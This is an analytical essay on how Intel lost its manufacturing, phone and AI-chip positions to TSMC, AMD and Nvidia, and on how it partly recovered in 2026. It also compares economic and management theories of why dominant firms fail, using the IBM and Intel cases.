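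The buybacks did make recovery harder. Intel has said that a new factory costs $25 billion to $30 billion for every 10,000 wafers it makes per week. At that price, $36 billion would have paid for the capacity to make 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, over a third of what SemiAnalysis thinks Intel needs to compete with TSMC. Building that capacity in 2018 would have been a poor investment because the process didn't work, but it would have been a good one if Intel had kept the cash until 2021.

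Two other possible explanations are complacency and overconfidence. In *Intel's Pearl Harbor Moment*, Nenni (2025) blamed complacency caused by a lack of competition. He quoted Mark Bohr, one of Intel's senior process engineers, who said in 2012 that foundries and their customers "won't be able to follow where Intel is going." That was reasonable at the time, because Intel had the only three-dimensional transistor in production. But complacent engineers do not usually aim for 2.7 times the density. Intel's engineers seem to have been overconfident because their earlier risky choices had succeeded, and without strong competitors, there may have been nobody to show them a safer way until TSMC did.

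Rumelt himself argues that Intel's strategy was too consistent. The whole company aimed to make the fastest x86 processor, and this worked very well for nearly thirty years. Intel's private design rules helped it reach new nodes first, but they also left it with processors that only its own factories could make, little experience working with outsiders, and phone chips that looked like small PC chips. This explanation connects the failures better than the other accounts do, though it doesn't show that 10 nm had to fail. With an easier density target, the same strategy might have produced a working process in 2016 or 2017.

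### Would better execution have kept the lead?

If Intel had chosen an easier target, it would probably have stayed ahead or level until about 2018, and AMD would have had a much smaller opportunity. Whether Intel could have kept that position through the 2020s depends on the cost of each new node. American Affairs agreed with Gelsinger that his predecessors missed a change in the economics of chipmaking. In the 2000s, transistor costs began falling more slowly, factories became more expensive, and fewer companies could afford the most advanced ones. A manufacturer with a shrinking share of advanced chips had to spread a growing fixed cost over fewer of them.

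Because of the learning curve, if TSMC had three times Intel's output on comparable nodes, Intel would have needed to offset a cost disadvantage of about 30% through better designs or higher prices to earn the same profit on each chip. Intel had done this for years with its x86 processors, but customers would pay extra only while those processors were faster. Even a perfectly managed Intel would have depended on a PC market that was no longer growing much.

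High volume does not guarantee success either. Samsung had its own phone and memory businesses as well as outside foundry customers, yet American Affairs reported that it was struggling at 3 nm by 2024. Patel and colleagues noted in April 2024 that TSMC's large customers also test new processes and reduce the risk for others, so TSMC benefits from their work as well as their orders. Samsung had fewer large customers to do this.

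The best way for Intel to gain volume was to manufacture chips for other companies. Thompson had argued for this in May 2013, when Intel's lead was still large. Gelsinger later named Intel's internal bias against foundry work as one of its three big misses, along with phones and AI. But Diane Bryant, a former Intel executive, told SiliconANGLE that the company had tried to build a foundry business five times and failed each time.

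Former members of Intel's board, writing in Fortune (2025), blamed missed deadlines and poor execution, but also Intel's plan to make chips for other companies without separating its factories from the business that sold its own chips. A firm such as Nvidia or Qualcomm would have to show its designs to a competitor and trust it to share factory space fairly during shortages. TSMC sold no chips under its own name, so its customers did not have this worry.

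## What did Intel lose to AMD and Nvidia, and how far has it recovered?

Delays to Intel's 10 nm manufacturing process gave AMD an opening in Intel's own market. AMD entered directly, with processors that used the same x86 instructions and ran the same programs. Intel lost more to Nvidia, which entered indirectly. Nvidia made graphics chips for video games, found a second market among scientists, and then became the main supplier of chips to companies training AI systems.

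### How AMD came back

AMD was struggling when it gave up its factories in 2008. Intel's 2009 settlement removed one obstacle to using outside foundries, but a contract with GlobalFoundries, the company that took over the factories, still restricted AMD. Culpium's *AMD Split Shackled Chipmaker for a Decade, Investigation Shows* (2024) traced that contract through AMD's filings. AMD had to buy nearly all its main processors from GlobalFoundries for up to 15 years. It paid the foundry's costs plus a margin, so each wafer cost more than when AMD ran the factories itself. Problems with GlobalFoundries' 32 nm process delayed one AMD processor by a year. In 2012 AMD took more than $1 billion in charges to buy temporary exemptions.

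GlobalFoundries later stopped developing a 7 nm process, and in January 2019 a revised contract let AMD use any foundry for chips at 7 nm and below. TSMC was already producing 7 nm chips in volume. AMD's revenue grew by 45% in 2020 and 68% in 2021.

But AMD's recovery had started before its move to TSMC. In 2017 it introduced a new design, Zen, in its Ryzen processors for PCs and its Epyc processors for servers. GlobalFoundries made the first generation. Forrest Norrod, the head of AMD's data-centre business, said in ITPro's *How AMD fought its way back to relevance* that Intel preferred to sell two processors for each server. AMD therefore put enough cores (independent processing units) into one Epyc to do the work of two Intel chips, and accepted a lower profit margin.

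AMD could afford so many cores partly because it built each Epyc from several small pieces of silicon. Small pieces are less likely to contain a defect. A simple estimate of yield is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the piece and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 50% of pieces measuring 7 cm² work, compared with 93% of those measuring 0.75 cm². These are roughly the sizes of Intel's largest server processors at the time and the computing pieces in AMD's second Epyc generation. The real gap was smaller, because Intel could switch off faulty cores and sell the chip as a cheaper model.

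Norrod thought the second generation mattered most because AMD delivered it on the date it had promised two years earlier. Computer makers needed to believe that AMD would keep producing good server chips before they designed machines around them. He said they had once treated Intel's manufacturing lead as a "law of nature", and Intel had just lost that lead.

### AMD's market share

The table shows AMD's share of x86 processors as measured by Mercury Research, which tracks chip shipments. Intel had nearly all the rest. The figures up to 2024 come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD gained consumer desktop and laptop CPU market share in 2024*. Most of the later ones come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* (2026) and CRN's *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (2026). HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share* gives the server revenue share for late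 2025. The latest quarter's figures come from Lilly's *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (2026) and HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel 5,1 százalékpontot nyert az asztali processzorok piacán* (2026).

| Quarter | Servers, by units | Servers, by revenue | Desktops, by units | Laptops, by units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 0.8% | no figure | 12.0% | no figure |
| Q4 2019 | 4.5% | no figure | 18.3% | 16.2% |
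| Q4 2021 | 10.7% | no figure | 16.2% | 21.6% |
| Q4 2023 | 23.1% | 31.8% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Q4 2024 | 25.1% | 35.5% | 27.1% | 23.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 28.8% | 41.3% | 36.4% | 26.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 33.2% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 28.3% |
| Q2 2026 | 34.5% | no figure | 34.9% | 28.9% |
| Q3 2026 | 35.5% | no figure | 29.9% | a new record |

AMD gained server share slowly at first, even though customers did not have to rewrite their programs. It had a good processor in 2017 and a better one in 2019, but took until 2023 to pass a fifth of the market. Large buyers probably wanted to test AMD's processors and see several generations arrive on time before switching.

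The revenue figures are worse for Intel than the unit figures because AMD sells more of the expensive models. In the first quarter of 2026, AMD sold 33.2% of server processors and received 46.2% of the revenue, so its average price was about 1.7 times Intel's. AMD calculates the revenue shares itself from Mercury's data, which gives it some freedom in what to count. But the unit figures may understate AMD's position in servers, because Intel counts as server processors the chips it sells for storage and networking equipment in data centres, and AMD does not. According to CRN, AMD's unit share in the second quarter of 2026 would have been 46.4% if both companies had counted the same way.

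The PC figures fluctuate more, partly because of supply. heise's *Processors* reported that Intel had switched some PC production to servers by late 2025, leaving a temporary gap that mainly affected laptops. In the third quarter of 2026, AMD's desktop share fell by about five points. HardverFokusz.hu reported Mercury's view that Intel had probably sent more chips to the desktop market because laptop demand had weakened. AMD also sells more of its chips to gamers, who were struggling to find graphics cards.

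Mercury's usual market shares leave out Arm processors. In a broader count for the third quarter of 2025, Arm chips had 13.7% of units, AMD 22.1% and Intel 64.2%, according to *AMD and ARM gain market share as Intel slips* (2025). Apple began replacing Intel's processors in its Macs with its own Arm designs in 2020, and the big cloud companies were doing the same in their data centres. Patel and colleagues quoted an Amazon executive who said that its Graviton chips made up more than half of the processor capacity Amazon had added over two years. These companies wrote or controlled much of their own software, so leaving x86 was easier for them than it would be for a typical office.

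### Why Intel missed AI chips

A central processor has a few powerful cores that are good at following complicated instructions one after another. A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simpler units that do similar calculations at the same time. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 tables takes a billion multiplications, but a GPU can do many of them at once because each of the million numbers in the answer can be worked out separately.

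In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let people program its GPUs in a language close to C. Before then, scientists who wanted to use a graphics chip had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing pictures. CUDA earned little at first, but it ran on Nvidia's ordinary gaming cards, so a student could learn it on a home computer. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two such cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Other researchers then adopted the method and Nvidia's cards.

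By that time Intel had already tried to make a graphics chip. Larrabee, which it described publicly in 2008, consisted of many small x86 cores, and Intel hoped programmers would prefer instructions they already knew. The chip and its software fell behind schedule, and Intel cancelled it as a graphics product in December 2009. It used the design in Xeon Phi, a range of processors for supercomputers, but later dropped that too. x86 compatibility helped little because programmers had to rewrite old x86 programs to use dozens of cores at once.

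Intel then bought other companies for their chip designs. In 2016 it acquired Nervana, an American start-up that was developing a chip for neural networks. In December 2019 it paid about $2 billion for Habana, an Israeli company with a competing design called Gaudi, and within two months it stopped work on Nervana's chips. Customers who had started writing software for Nervana had to begin again. Intel was also developing a large GPU, which used different software from Gaudi.

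Gaudi could be cheaper than Nvidia's chips, but customers also had to consider the software. AI researchers usually write programs with a general tool such as PyTorch, which calls on libraries of ready-made operations. Nvidia's engineers had spent years tuning those operations for its chips. A competitor needs good versions of nearly all of them, because a few slow ones can delay the whole job. If a rival chip matches Nvidia's on 95% of the work but takes 20 times as long on the other 5%, the whole job takes 0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 times as long.

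CUDA had the indirect network effects that had once protected x86. Researchers published code that ran on Nvidia's chips, the code attracted more users, and toolmakers supported Nvidia's chips first. A company could move away from CUDA, but its engineers would spend months adapting and checking their programs while competitors trained new models.

Gelsinger forecast more than $500 million in sales of Gaudi chips for 2024, but in October he admitted that Intel would miss the target. He blamed the transition between chip generations and software that customers found hard to use. Nvidia's data-centre sales in roughly the same year were about 230 times the target. Patel and colleagues judged that neither the newest Gaudi nor its planned successor, Falcon Shores, could compete with AMD's chips, "let alone Nvidia's". Intel cancelled the commercial version of Falcon Shores a month later.

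The companies' annual results show how the balance changed. Nvidia's financial years end in the following January.

| Year | Intel's data-centre division | Nvidia's data-centre sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $17.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 2020 | $26.1 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2022 | $19.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 2023 | $15.5 billion | $47.5 billion |
| 2024 | $12.8 billion | $115.2 billion |

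Intel moved some businesses out of its data-centre division during these years, which exaggerates the division's decline. By the 2024 definition, its sales in 2023 were about $12.6 billion, so they did not fall between 2023 and 2024. But even at their peak, the division's sales were less than a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024.

A lack of money alone does not explain why Intel missed this market, since Habana cost a small fraction of what Intel spent on buying back its own shares. Intel fell behind partly because it kept changing designs, while Nvidia improved one software system for more than 15 years. Nvidia also won over programmers when the market was too small to interest a company of Intel's size. By the time the market was obviously valuable, most of the useful code already ran on Nvidia's chips.

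AMD, which had owned a graphics business since 2006, was late too. But in 2026 its chief executive, Lisa Su, said sales of its Instinct AI chips could pass $30 billion in 2027, according to CRN. Nvidia's software advantage is weaker with the largest AI companies because they can employ engineers to adapt their programs for a cheaper chip.

### The 2024 crisis and the rescue

Intel's revenue reached $79 billion in 2021, when people working from home were buying new PCs, and fell to $53 billion in 2024, slightly less than in 2011. Over the same years, Gelsinger spent roughly $25 billion a year on factories and equipment so that Intel could catch up with TSMC and make chips for other companies. But Intel did not attract many outside customers, and its foundry division had an operating loss of $13.4 billion in 2024.

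That year Intel suspended its dividend, announced about 15,000 job cuts and reported a net loss of $18.8 billion, its first annual loss since 1986. Much of the loss was an accounting write-down of equipment, earlier acquisitions and tax benefits that Intel no longer expected to use, but the company still did not have enough cash for its plans. Patel and colleagues estimated that the foundry needed $36.5 billion for equipment over the next three years, and at least another $15 billion for buildings and other costs.

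In December 2024 the board forced Gelsinger out. According to Patel and colleagues, the directors were unhappy with an updated spending plan he had just shown them. Lip-Bu Tan, a chip investor and former Intel director, became chief executive in March 2025.

Three investors bought newly issued Intel shares in August and September 2025.

| Investor | Amount | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor | $2 billion | A small stake at $23 a share |
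| US government | $8.9 billion | Just under 10% of Intel at $20.47 a share |
| Nvidia | $5 billion | An agreement for Intel to design x86 processors that connect to Nvidia's AI chips |

Greg Ernst, Intel's chief revenue officer, said that Intel had chosen SoftBank and Nvidia from a short list of partners but had not planned the government's investment (Ahmed, 2026, *Intel's share price just blew the doors off*). The government's investment followed a dispute in which President Trump demanded that Tan resign over past investments in Chinese chip companies, then changed his mind after they met.

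Most of the government's money came from grants that the previous administration had awarded Intel for building factories and making military chips but had not yet paid. Intel gave up shares for money it had expected to receive as grants, but it no longer had to worry that the new administration might withhold it. Nvidia's investment supported Intel's processor business but did not commit Nvidia to using Intel's factories. The three investments totaled $15.9 billion, less than a third of what SemiAnalysis thought the foundry needed.

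### The recovery of 2026

Demand for server processors rose sharply as AI companies began selling agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent that fixes a fault in a program, for example, uses a GPU to decide what to do, but ordinary processors open the files, run the tests and search the databases. Ernst told Ahmed that demand had "gone through the roof" for this reason. AMD benefited too. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported that Su called agents "the next killer app" for processors in the cloud.

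Intel's shares rose 24% to a record on 24 April 2026, after a strong sales forecast. By then the government's stake was worth $36 billion, four times what it had paid. The shares set another record when Trump announced that Intel would make some of Apple's chips. Khan (2026), on the investment site Barchart, reported that Apple had begun test production on 18A-P, a version of Intel's newest manufacturing process, and that the plan covered processors for some MacBooks and iPads. The shares were then up more than 260% since January, but neither Apple nor Intel had confirmed the agreement.

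In October Intel reported third-quarter revenue of $16.5 billion, 21% more than a year earlier, with data-centre sales up 78% to $7.3 billion. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 5.0% to 15.3% (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*). Intel had also sold $23 billion of new shares to the public, more than SoftBank, Nvidia and the government had invested combined. It could raise so much only because its share price had risen.

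Intel's shares fell by about 16% within hours of the results. According to Martin (2026), in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*, Intel disappointed investors by forecasting a fourth-quarter profit of 25 cents a share, when analysts had expected 44. PC sales were the main weakness. AI data centres were buying so many memory chips that PCs had become more expensive, and Intel expected the slump to last at least until mid-2027. Sales in its PC division fell 5% to $8.1 billion, though the division was still larger than the data-centre division.

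### What Intel regained and what it did not

Intel's finances have recovered, its server sales are growing again, and it can again raise money from investors. It has not regained its share of the server market, which fell again in the quarter when its data-centre sales grew fastest. AMD's data-centre sales, which include its AI chips, rose 97% to $8.5 billion in that quarter, while Intel's were $7.3 billion. AMD's data-centre division had already outsold Intel's in the last quarter of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar's *AMD says it will outsell Intel for the first time* reported that AMD expected total revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $15 billion to $16 billion for Intel. In 2011, Intel's revenue was eight times AMD's.

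Intel's overall x86 share rose from 65.9% to 66.1% in the third quarter, its first increase in more than a year. The gain came from desktop PCs, in a shrinking market, and Intel might lose it when laptop demand recovers and its factories return to their usual mix of products.

The manufacturing business is also far from a full recovery. Intel Foundry's quarterly revenue rose 58% to $6.7 billion, but Martin noted that $6.3 billion of transactions between Intel's own divisions cancelled out in the company's accounts. Only about $0.4 billion, or 6% of the foundry's revenue, came from outside customers. Tan said he was encouraged by talks with several potential customers but would not name them. A large order from Apple would be the first good evidence that Intel had overcome customers' old reluctance to share designs with a competitor. Test production is a much smaller commitment, because Apple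 can still leave its main orders with TSMC.

Intel has not won a strong position in AI chips either. It is developing new GPUs for running trained models, and demonstrated Meta's software on them in 2026, but its recovery in data centres has come mainly from its traditional processors. Patel and colleagues argued in 2024 that nothing could stop x86 from losing its place in data centres, and that Intel should concentrate on its foundry. They were right that Intel would keep losing share, but did not foresee that the whole market would grow fast enough to make Intel's processor business valuable again.

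State support probably mattered more to the foundry than to the processor business. The government's cash was small compared with Intel's needs, and Intel would have received much of it as grants anyway. But Trump credited the Apple agreement to a year of negotiations led by his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, when the government already owned a tenth of Intel. Apple may have wanted a second manufacturer for commercial reasons, such as reducing its dependence on Taiwan, but it had not acted on them before.

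The effect of TSMC's shortages is harder to assess. AMD depends on TSMC, which also makes Apple's and Nvidia's most advanced chips, and it admitted in 2026 that it could not meet demand. Some customers who preferred AMD's Epyc processors must have bought Intel's because they could get them sooner. But Intel was short of server processors too, and AMD still gained server share in all three quarters, so TSMC's shortages probably slowed Intel's losses without reversing them. If TSMC adds enough capacity for AMD, Intel will have to win those customers on price and performance.

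## Which theories of why incumbents fail fit the two cases?

IBM invented the RISC processor and Intel owned a phone-chip business before the iPhone existed, but other companies made most of the money from both kinds of chip. Economists usually explain such failures by incentives, because a new product is often worth less to a firm that already has a profitable one. Management researchers look more at how successful firms choose projects and organize their engineers. The two groups expect incumbents to fail in different circumstances, so the history of IBM and Intel can help us choose between their explanations.

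### What an incumbent gains from a new product

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from its product and could develop a better one that would earn 120. The new product would replace the old one, so the monopolist would gain only 20. An entrant, with no old product to lose, would gain the full 120. If development cost the equivalent of 60 a year, the entrant would go ahead and the monopolist would not. Economists call this the replacement effect, and they call the sales a firm's new product takes from its old one cannibalisation.

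In *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a monopolist gains less from an invention that cuts production costs than an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the new method is so cheap that the old one cannot compete, both can earn the same from it, but the monopolist has to subtract the profit it was already making. If the saving is smaller, the old method limits what the inventor can charge. The inventor still gains more, because a competitive industry sells more units than a monopolist and the saving applies to all of them.

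The replacement effect weakens in relative terms as the invention becomes more valuable. If the new product in the example were worth 1,000, the monopolist would gain 900 and the entrant 1,000. Arrow's argument therefore explains why a firm might delay a slightly better substitute for its own product, but not why it would stay out of a very large new market.

Arrow also assumed that nobody except the monopolist could invent anything for its market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in 1982. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for a patent, and whoever spends more is certain to get it. Suppose that if the entrant wins, the two firms compete and earn 50 each. The incumbent would then earn 70 less than the 120 it could have had by keeping the market to itself, while the entrant would gain only 50. The incumbent is therefore willing to spend more, and it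 remains a monopolist. If M is the profit of a single firm with the new product, and D is what each of two competing firms would earn, the incumbent spends more when

M − D > D, or M > 2D

This is usually true, because competition lowers prices and two rivals together earn less than one monopolist.

Economists call this motive pre-emption. It depends on the assumption that money guarantees success. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that when success is uncertain, the incumbent invests less than its challenger and gets the patent less than half the time. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because its old product keeps earning 100 a year until somebody succeeds. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that an entrant can sell its patent. In the example, the patent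 is worth 50 to the entrant and 70 to the incumbent, so both would gain from a sale at 60. The incumbent would then keep its monopoly even though the entrant did the inventing.

Arrow's result also applies less neatly to new products than to cheaper methods. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) points out that a monopolist can sell an old product and a new one at the same time to different customers. If the old product in the example still earned 40 after the new one arrived, the monopolist would gain 60 instead of 20.

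Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, offered a way to reconcile these arguments. A firm has a strong incentive to innovate if a better product would win or protect profitable sales, and a weak one if customers will stay anyway. IBM's incentive was weak when it delayed RISC, because switching costs protected its mainframe sales and so gave it less reason to risk them on a cheaper machine.

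### How much cannibalisation delayed disk makers

The replacement effect and pre-emption work in opposite directions, so finding out which is stronger takes measurement. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured both among hard disk makers. The industry moved through five sizes of disk, from 14 inches to 2.5. According to Igami's 2013 draft, only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years later than the entrants.

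Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disks between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into desktop PCs. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes, and therefore how many of its own 5.25-inch sales a firm would lose by selling 3.5-inch disks. Igami then calculated what firms would earn with any number of competitors, and found the one-time costs of adopting the new disk that best explained when each firm had adopted it, left the industry or waited.

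The model could then simulate what would have happened without one of the influences. The table gives results from the draft. The gap is the difference between the percentage of entrants and the percentage of incumbents that had adopted the new disk, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Version of the model | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Closest to what happened | 10.3 |
| Each incumbent's old and new businesses act as separate firms | 5.3 |
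| Firms ignore their own effect on competitors | 16.5 |
| Incumbents and entrants pay the same to adopt | 51.7 |

Splitting the incumbents in two roughly halved the delay. In the published version, cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap. Without pre-emption, incumbents would have waited longer. Igami's readers in management were probably most surprised that incumbents paid less than half as much as entrants to adopt the new disk, because their slowness had looked like a sign that change was hard for them. This comparison may overstate the incumbents' advantage, because an entrant's cost also included the price of joining the industry, most of which it could recover by selling up.

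Igami's model has limits that matter for IBM and Intel. Igami chose two products that competed directly, which is where cannibalisation should be strongest. The model also assumes that every firm correctly foresaw demand and production costs, so it cannot measure how often managers were wrong. It therefore leaves out mistakes like Paul Otellini's refusal to make Apple's phone chip, which was based on a forecast that was off by a factor of a hundred. IBM tried something like Igami's separate firms when it set up the PC group, but the group still shared IBM's reputation, which caused diseconomies of scope that the model does not include.

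Bresnahan gave an example from PC software that is hard to explain by incentives. Lotus led in spreadsheets and WordPerfect in word processing until Microsoft's Excel and Word overtook them. All three companies had reason to want the business that became Microsoft Office, which Bresnahan called the most valuable monopoly in history. Lotus and WordPerfect were also young firms, not old ones attached to an old technology, and had replaced earlier leaders only a few years before.

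### Serving the best customers

Christensen (1997) also studied disk makers in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, because they rose and fell faster than almost any other kind of company. A friend had advised him that geneticists prefer studying fruit flies to humans because fruit fly generations pass quickly.

Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, argued that good management can cause a company to fail, in a process he called disruption. For example, a firm that sells large disks to mainframe manufacturers asks them about a smaller disk that holds less data, and they do not want it. The firm sensibly spends its research budget on larger capacity, which its customers will pay for. A new company sells the small disk to makers of minicomputers, who care more about size and price. The small disk improves every year until it is good enough for mainframes too, and by then the new company has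 years of experience and lower costs.

Disruption is a form of indirect entry, but Christensen added a specific reason why the incumbent does not respond. The firm could make the new product and would benefit from doing so, but its usual process for choosing projects screens out anything its best customers do not want. In Arrow's argument, by contrast, the firm understands the new product and calculates that it has little to gain.

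In *The Disruption Machine*, a 2014 article in The New Yorker, the historian Jill Lepore argued that Christensen had hand-picked the cases behind his theory of disruption and stopped following some of them too early. Seagate, for example, was slow to make 3.5-inch disks but later became one of the industry's leaders. Christensen replied in an interview that he had answered all these points in later books and articles. He had earlier said that statistical studies were too blunt to detect disruption, and that close study of individual cases supported the theory.

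Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined that claim in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They interviewed about 80 experts, most of them academics, about the 77 examples in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, with at least one expert for each example. The researchers did not mention disruption until the end of each interview. When experts disagreed about an example, the researchers counted the answer that favoured Christensen.

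| Condition | Cases that met it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The products improved faster than most customers could use | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 |
| Incumbents lost significant market share | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) described this as "a very literal view" of the theory. The second condition excludes most of the cases, since only 17 met it. But Christensen also thought disruption could begin with people who had never bought the old product, so a case that fails this condition could still involve a neglected market. The results for the last two conditions are harder to dismiss. Christensen chose these cases as examples of incumbents that lost even though they could have responded, but in 30 of them the experts thought the incumbents could not have responded, and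 in 29 the incumbents did not lose much.

King and Baatartogtokh found other explanations that fitted many of the cases. In at least 40%, a change such as the spread of railways or the internet made size more valuable, and whichever firm grew first won. In at least 30%, there were so many entrants that one of them was likely to find the best design. Suppose an incumbent has a 20% chance of finding it and each of 20 entrants has a 5% chance. The incumbent is four times as likely to succeed as any single entrant, but the chance that at least one entrant succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). This second explanation fits the early PC industry, in which small companies tried many designs and programs before IBM arrived.

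### Familiar parts and narrow strategies

In their 1990 article *Architectural Innovation*, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied firms that lost to products made of familiar parts. An architectural innovation changes how the parts of a product work together but leaves the parts much the same. A company usually has a group of engineers for each part, and over the years the groups learn what they need to tell one another. When the connections between the parts change, every group may still do its own job well, but nobody is responsible for noticing that the parts no longer fit together.

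Henderson and Clark's evidence came from aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer to print circuits. *The Other Disruption* (2017) describes four waves of change in this industry, each of which altered how manufacturers put the machines together. Prices stayed stable throughout, so cheap products did not displace the leaders as they do in Christensen's examples. When Canon introduced a new aligner, engineers at Kasper, an established maker, examined it and decided it was a copy of their own. Canon had redesigned the mechanism that held the mask a small distance from the wafer, and Kasper's engineers did not see how much this changed the rest of the machine.

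Robert Burgelman, who had described how Intel's middle managers moved the company out of memory chips, published a less flattering account of its later years in 2002. While Andy Grove was chief executive, from 1987 to 1998, Intel put nearly all its effort into x86 processors for PCs. Burgelman thought this made Intel very effective, because the whole company worked towards one aim and grew with the PC market, but it left little room for projects that started lower down and did not help sell PCs. The processor business that saved Intel in 1985 had itself started lower down. On Burgelman's account, a company like Intel should do very well until its main market slows, then find that its new businesses are weak because they grew up serving the old one. His evidence comes from years of interviews at a single firm, so it shows how the process worked there but not how common it is.

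### The theories and the cases

The table compares each theory with what happened in the five cases. "No test" means the theory makes no clear prediction for that case, or the evidence cannot show whether the prediction was right.

| Theory | IBM mainframes | IBM PC | Intel in phones | Intel in manufacturing | Intel in AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement effect (Arrow) | Fits: managers delayed RISC | Fails: IBM entered quickly | Fails: phones did not replace PCs | Fails: Intel tried to advance too fast | Fails: Intel tried several times |
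| Pre-emption (Gilbert and Newbery) | Fails: others sold RISC computers first | No test: PCs were no threat in 1981 | No test: phones were no threat in 2006 | Partly fits: Intel spent heavily but still fell behind | Fails: Intel bought start-ups too late |
| Disruption (Christensen) | Partly fits: smaller machines improved, but IBM sold them too | Fails: IBM saw the market and led it | Fits: low prices put Intel off | Fails: TSMC won with the most advanced chips | Partly fits: GPUs came from games, but were better at the work |
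| Architectural innovation (Henderson and Clark) | Partly fits: networks joined familiar machines in a new way | Partly fits: the PS/2 but not the first PC | Partly fits: Intel's chips had no built-in modem | Partly fits: trouble with outside tools, but not the density target | No test: chips and software both changed |
| Narrowing strategy (Burgelman) | Fails: IBM sold many kinds of computer | Partly fits: IBM redesigned the PC around its mainframes | Fits: phones suited none of Intel's strengths | Partly fits: the slow recovery, but not the 10 nm failure | Partly fits: Larrabee, but not the start-ups |

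Disruption fits Intel's failure in phones better than any other case. Phone chips were cheap, Intel's best customers had no use for them, and phone chip makers later moved into Intel's main market, as Apple did with its Macs. But Intel knew the theory. Christensen later recalled that Grove had invited him to explain it to Intel's managers, and that the company then launched the Celeron, a cheap PC processor, in 1998. Intel protected the low end of its PC market but still missed the phone market.

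The replacement effect does not explain Intel's failure in phones, because few people in 2006 would have bought a phone instead of a PC. Phone chips did compete with PC processors for factory space, but any product would have done so in a full factory, and Intel could have ended that competition by building another one. Another factory would not have removed a replacement effect, which depends on customers choosing between the two products.

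None of the theories explains the 10 nm failure well. Most concern firms that neglect a new technology or understand it too late, but Intel chose the right one and set a target that its engineers could not reach in time. Reinganum's argument comes closest, because in it a rich incumbent can spend heavily and still lose. Diseconomies of scope do more to explain Intel's later trouble winning foundry customers.

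Architectural innovation partly fits four of the five cases, but this is weak evidence for the theory. Almost every new product rearranges some existing parts, so after a company fails, a researcher can nearly always find a connection between parts that the company did not understand. To test the theory properly, the researcher would have to say which connections mattered before knowing who had won.

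### Focus in winners, blindness in losers

In most histories of business failure, knowing the outcome affects how a company's behaviour is described. Intel's habit of favouring its most profitable chips looks like focus when it explains the company's exit from memory, and like blindness when it explains its failure in phones. Nvidia persisted with CUDA and Intel with x86 cores, but only Nvidia's persistence now looks like foresight.

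Bresnahan and colleagues criticized judging companies well or badly organized after the result is known. They argued that IBM was excellently managed when it lost control of the PC and remained well organized for mainframes. If they are right, a list of IBM's weaknesses in 1985 would have given little warning.

One way to avoid hindsight bias is to judge a decision by what managers knew when they made it. Given the forecast he had, Otellini was right to refuse Apple's price, and the mistake was in the forecast. A second way is to study firms that behaved the same way and did not fail, as Igami did by including every major disk maker. The hardest test is to predict an outcome and then see whether it happens.

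Christensen made several predictions that turned out to be wrong. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower warned that disk makers that stayed with 2.5-inch disks would lose to firms making 1.8-inch ones. When an executive at Conner Peripherals disagreed in print, they replied that he was making the very mistake they had described. The executive was right, and nobody makes 1.8-inch disks any more. Christensen also expected the iPhone to fail. According to King and Baatartogtokh, a start-up with a very thin camera hoped that the large manufacturers would ignore it, as the theory suggested they would. One of them noticed, brought out a better camera and drove the start-up out of the market.

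## How common is it for a dominant technology firm to be displaced?

IBM and Intel are famous examples partly because they fell. *Failures of Large Computer Companies* (Russell, Singh and colleagues, 2006), a student course project, covers Apple, IBM, DEC and Silicon Graphics because all four had lost leading positions. A study like this can explain how leaders fall, but it can't show how often they do, because it leaves out the companies that stayed on top.

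Whether a firm counts as displaced also depends on when the researcher looks. Apple lost money in 1996 and 1997 but had recovered by the time the students wrote about it. *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* (Langlois 2024) listed it as the world's most valuable company, at $2.89 trillion.

### What counts as a long reign?

To measure how often leaders lose their place, researchers have to follow many markets, including uneventful ones. They also have to decide how long a leader must stay on top to count as lasting, because a typical span of 20 years could be taken to support either of two opposing views. Economists who follow the business historian Alfred Chandler expect leaders to last because of their superior abilities, while those who follow Joseph Schumpeter expect new products to overthrow them.

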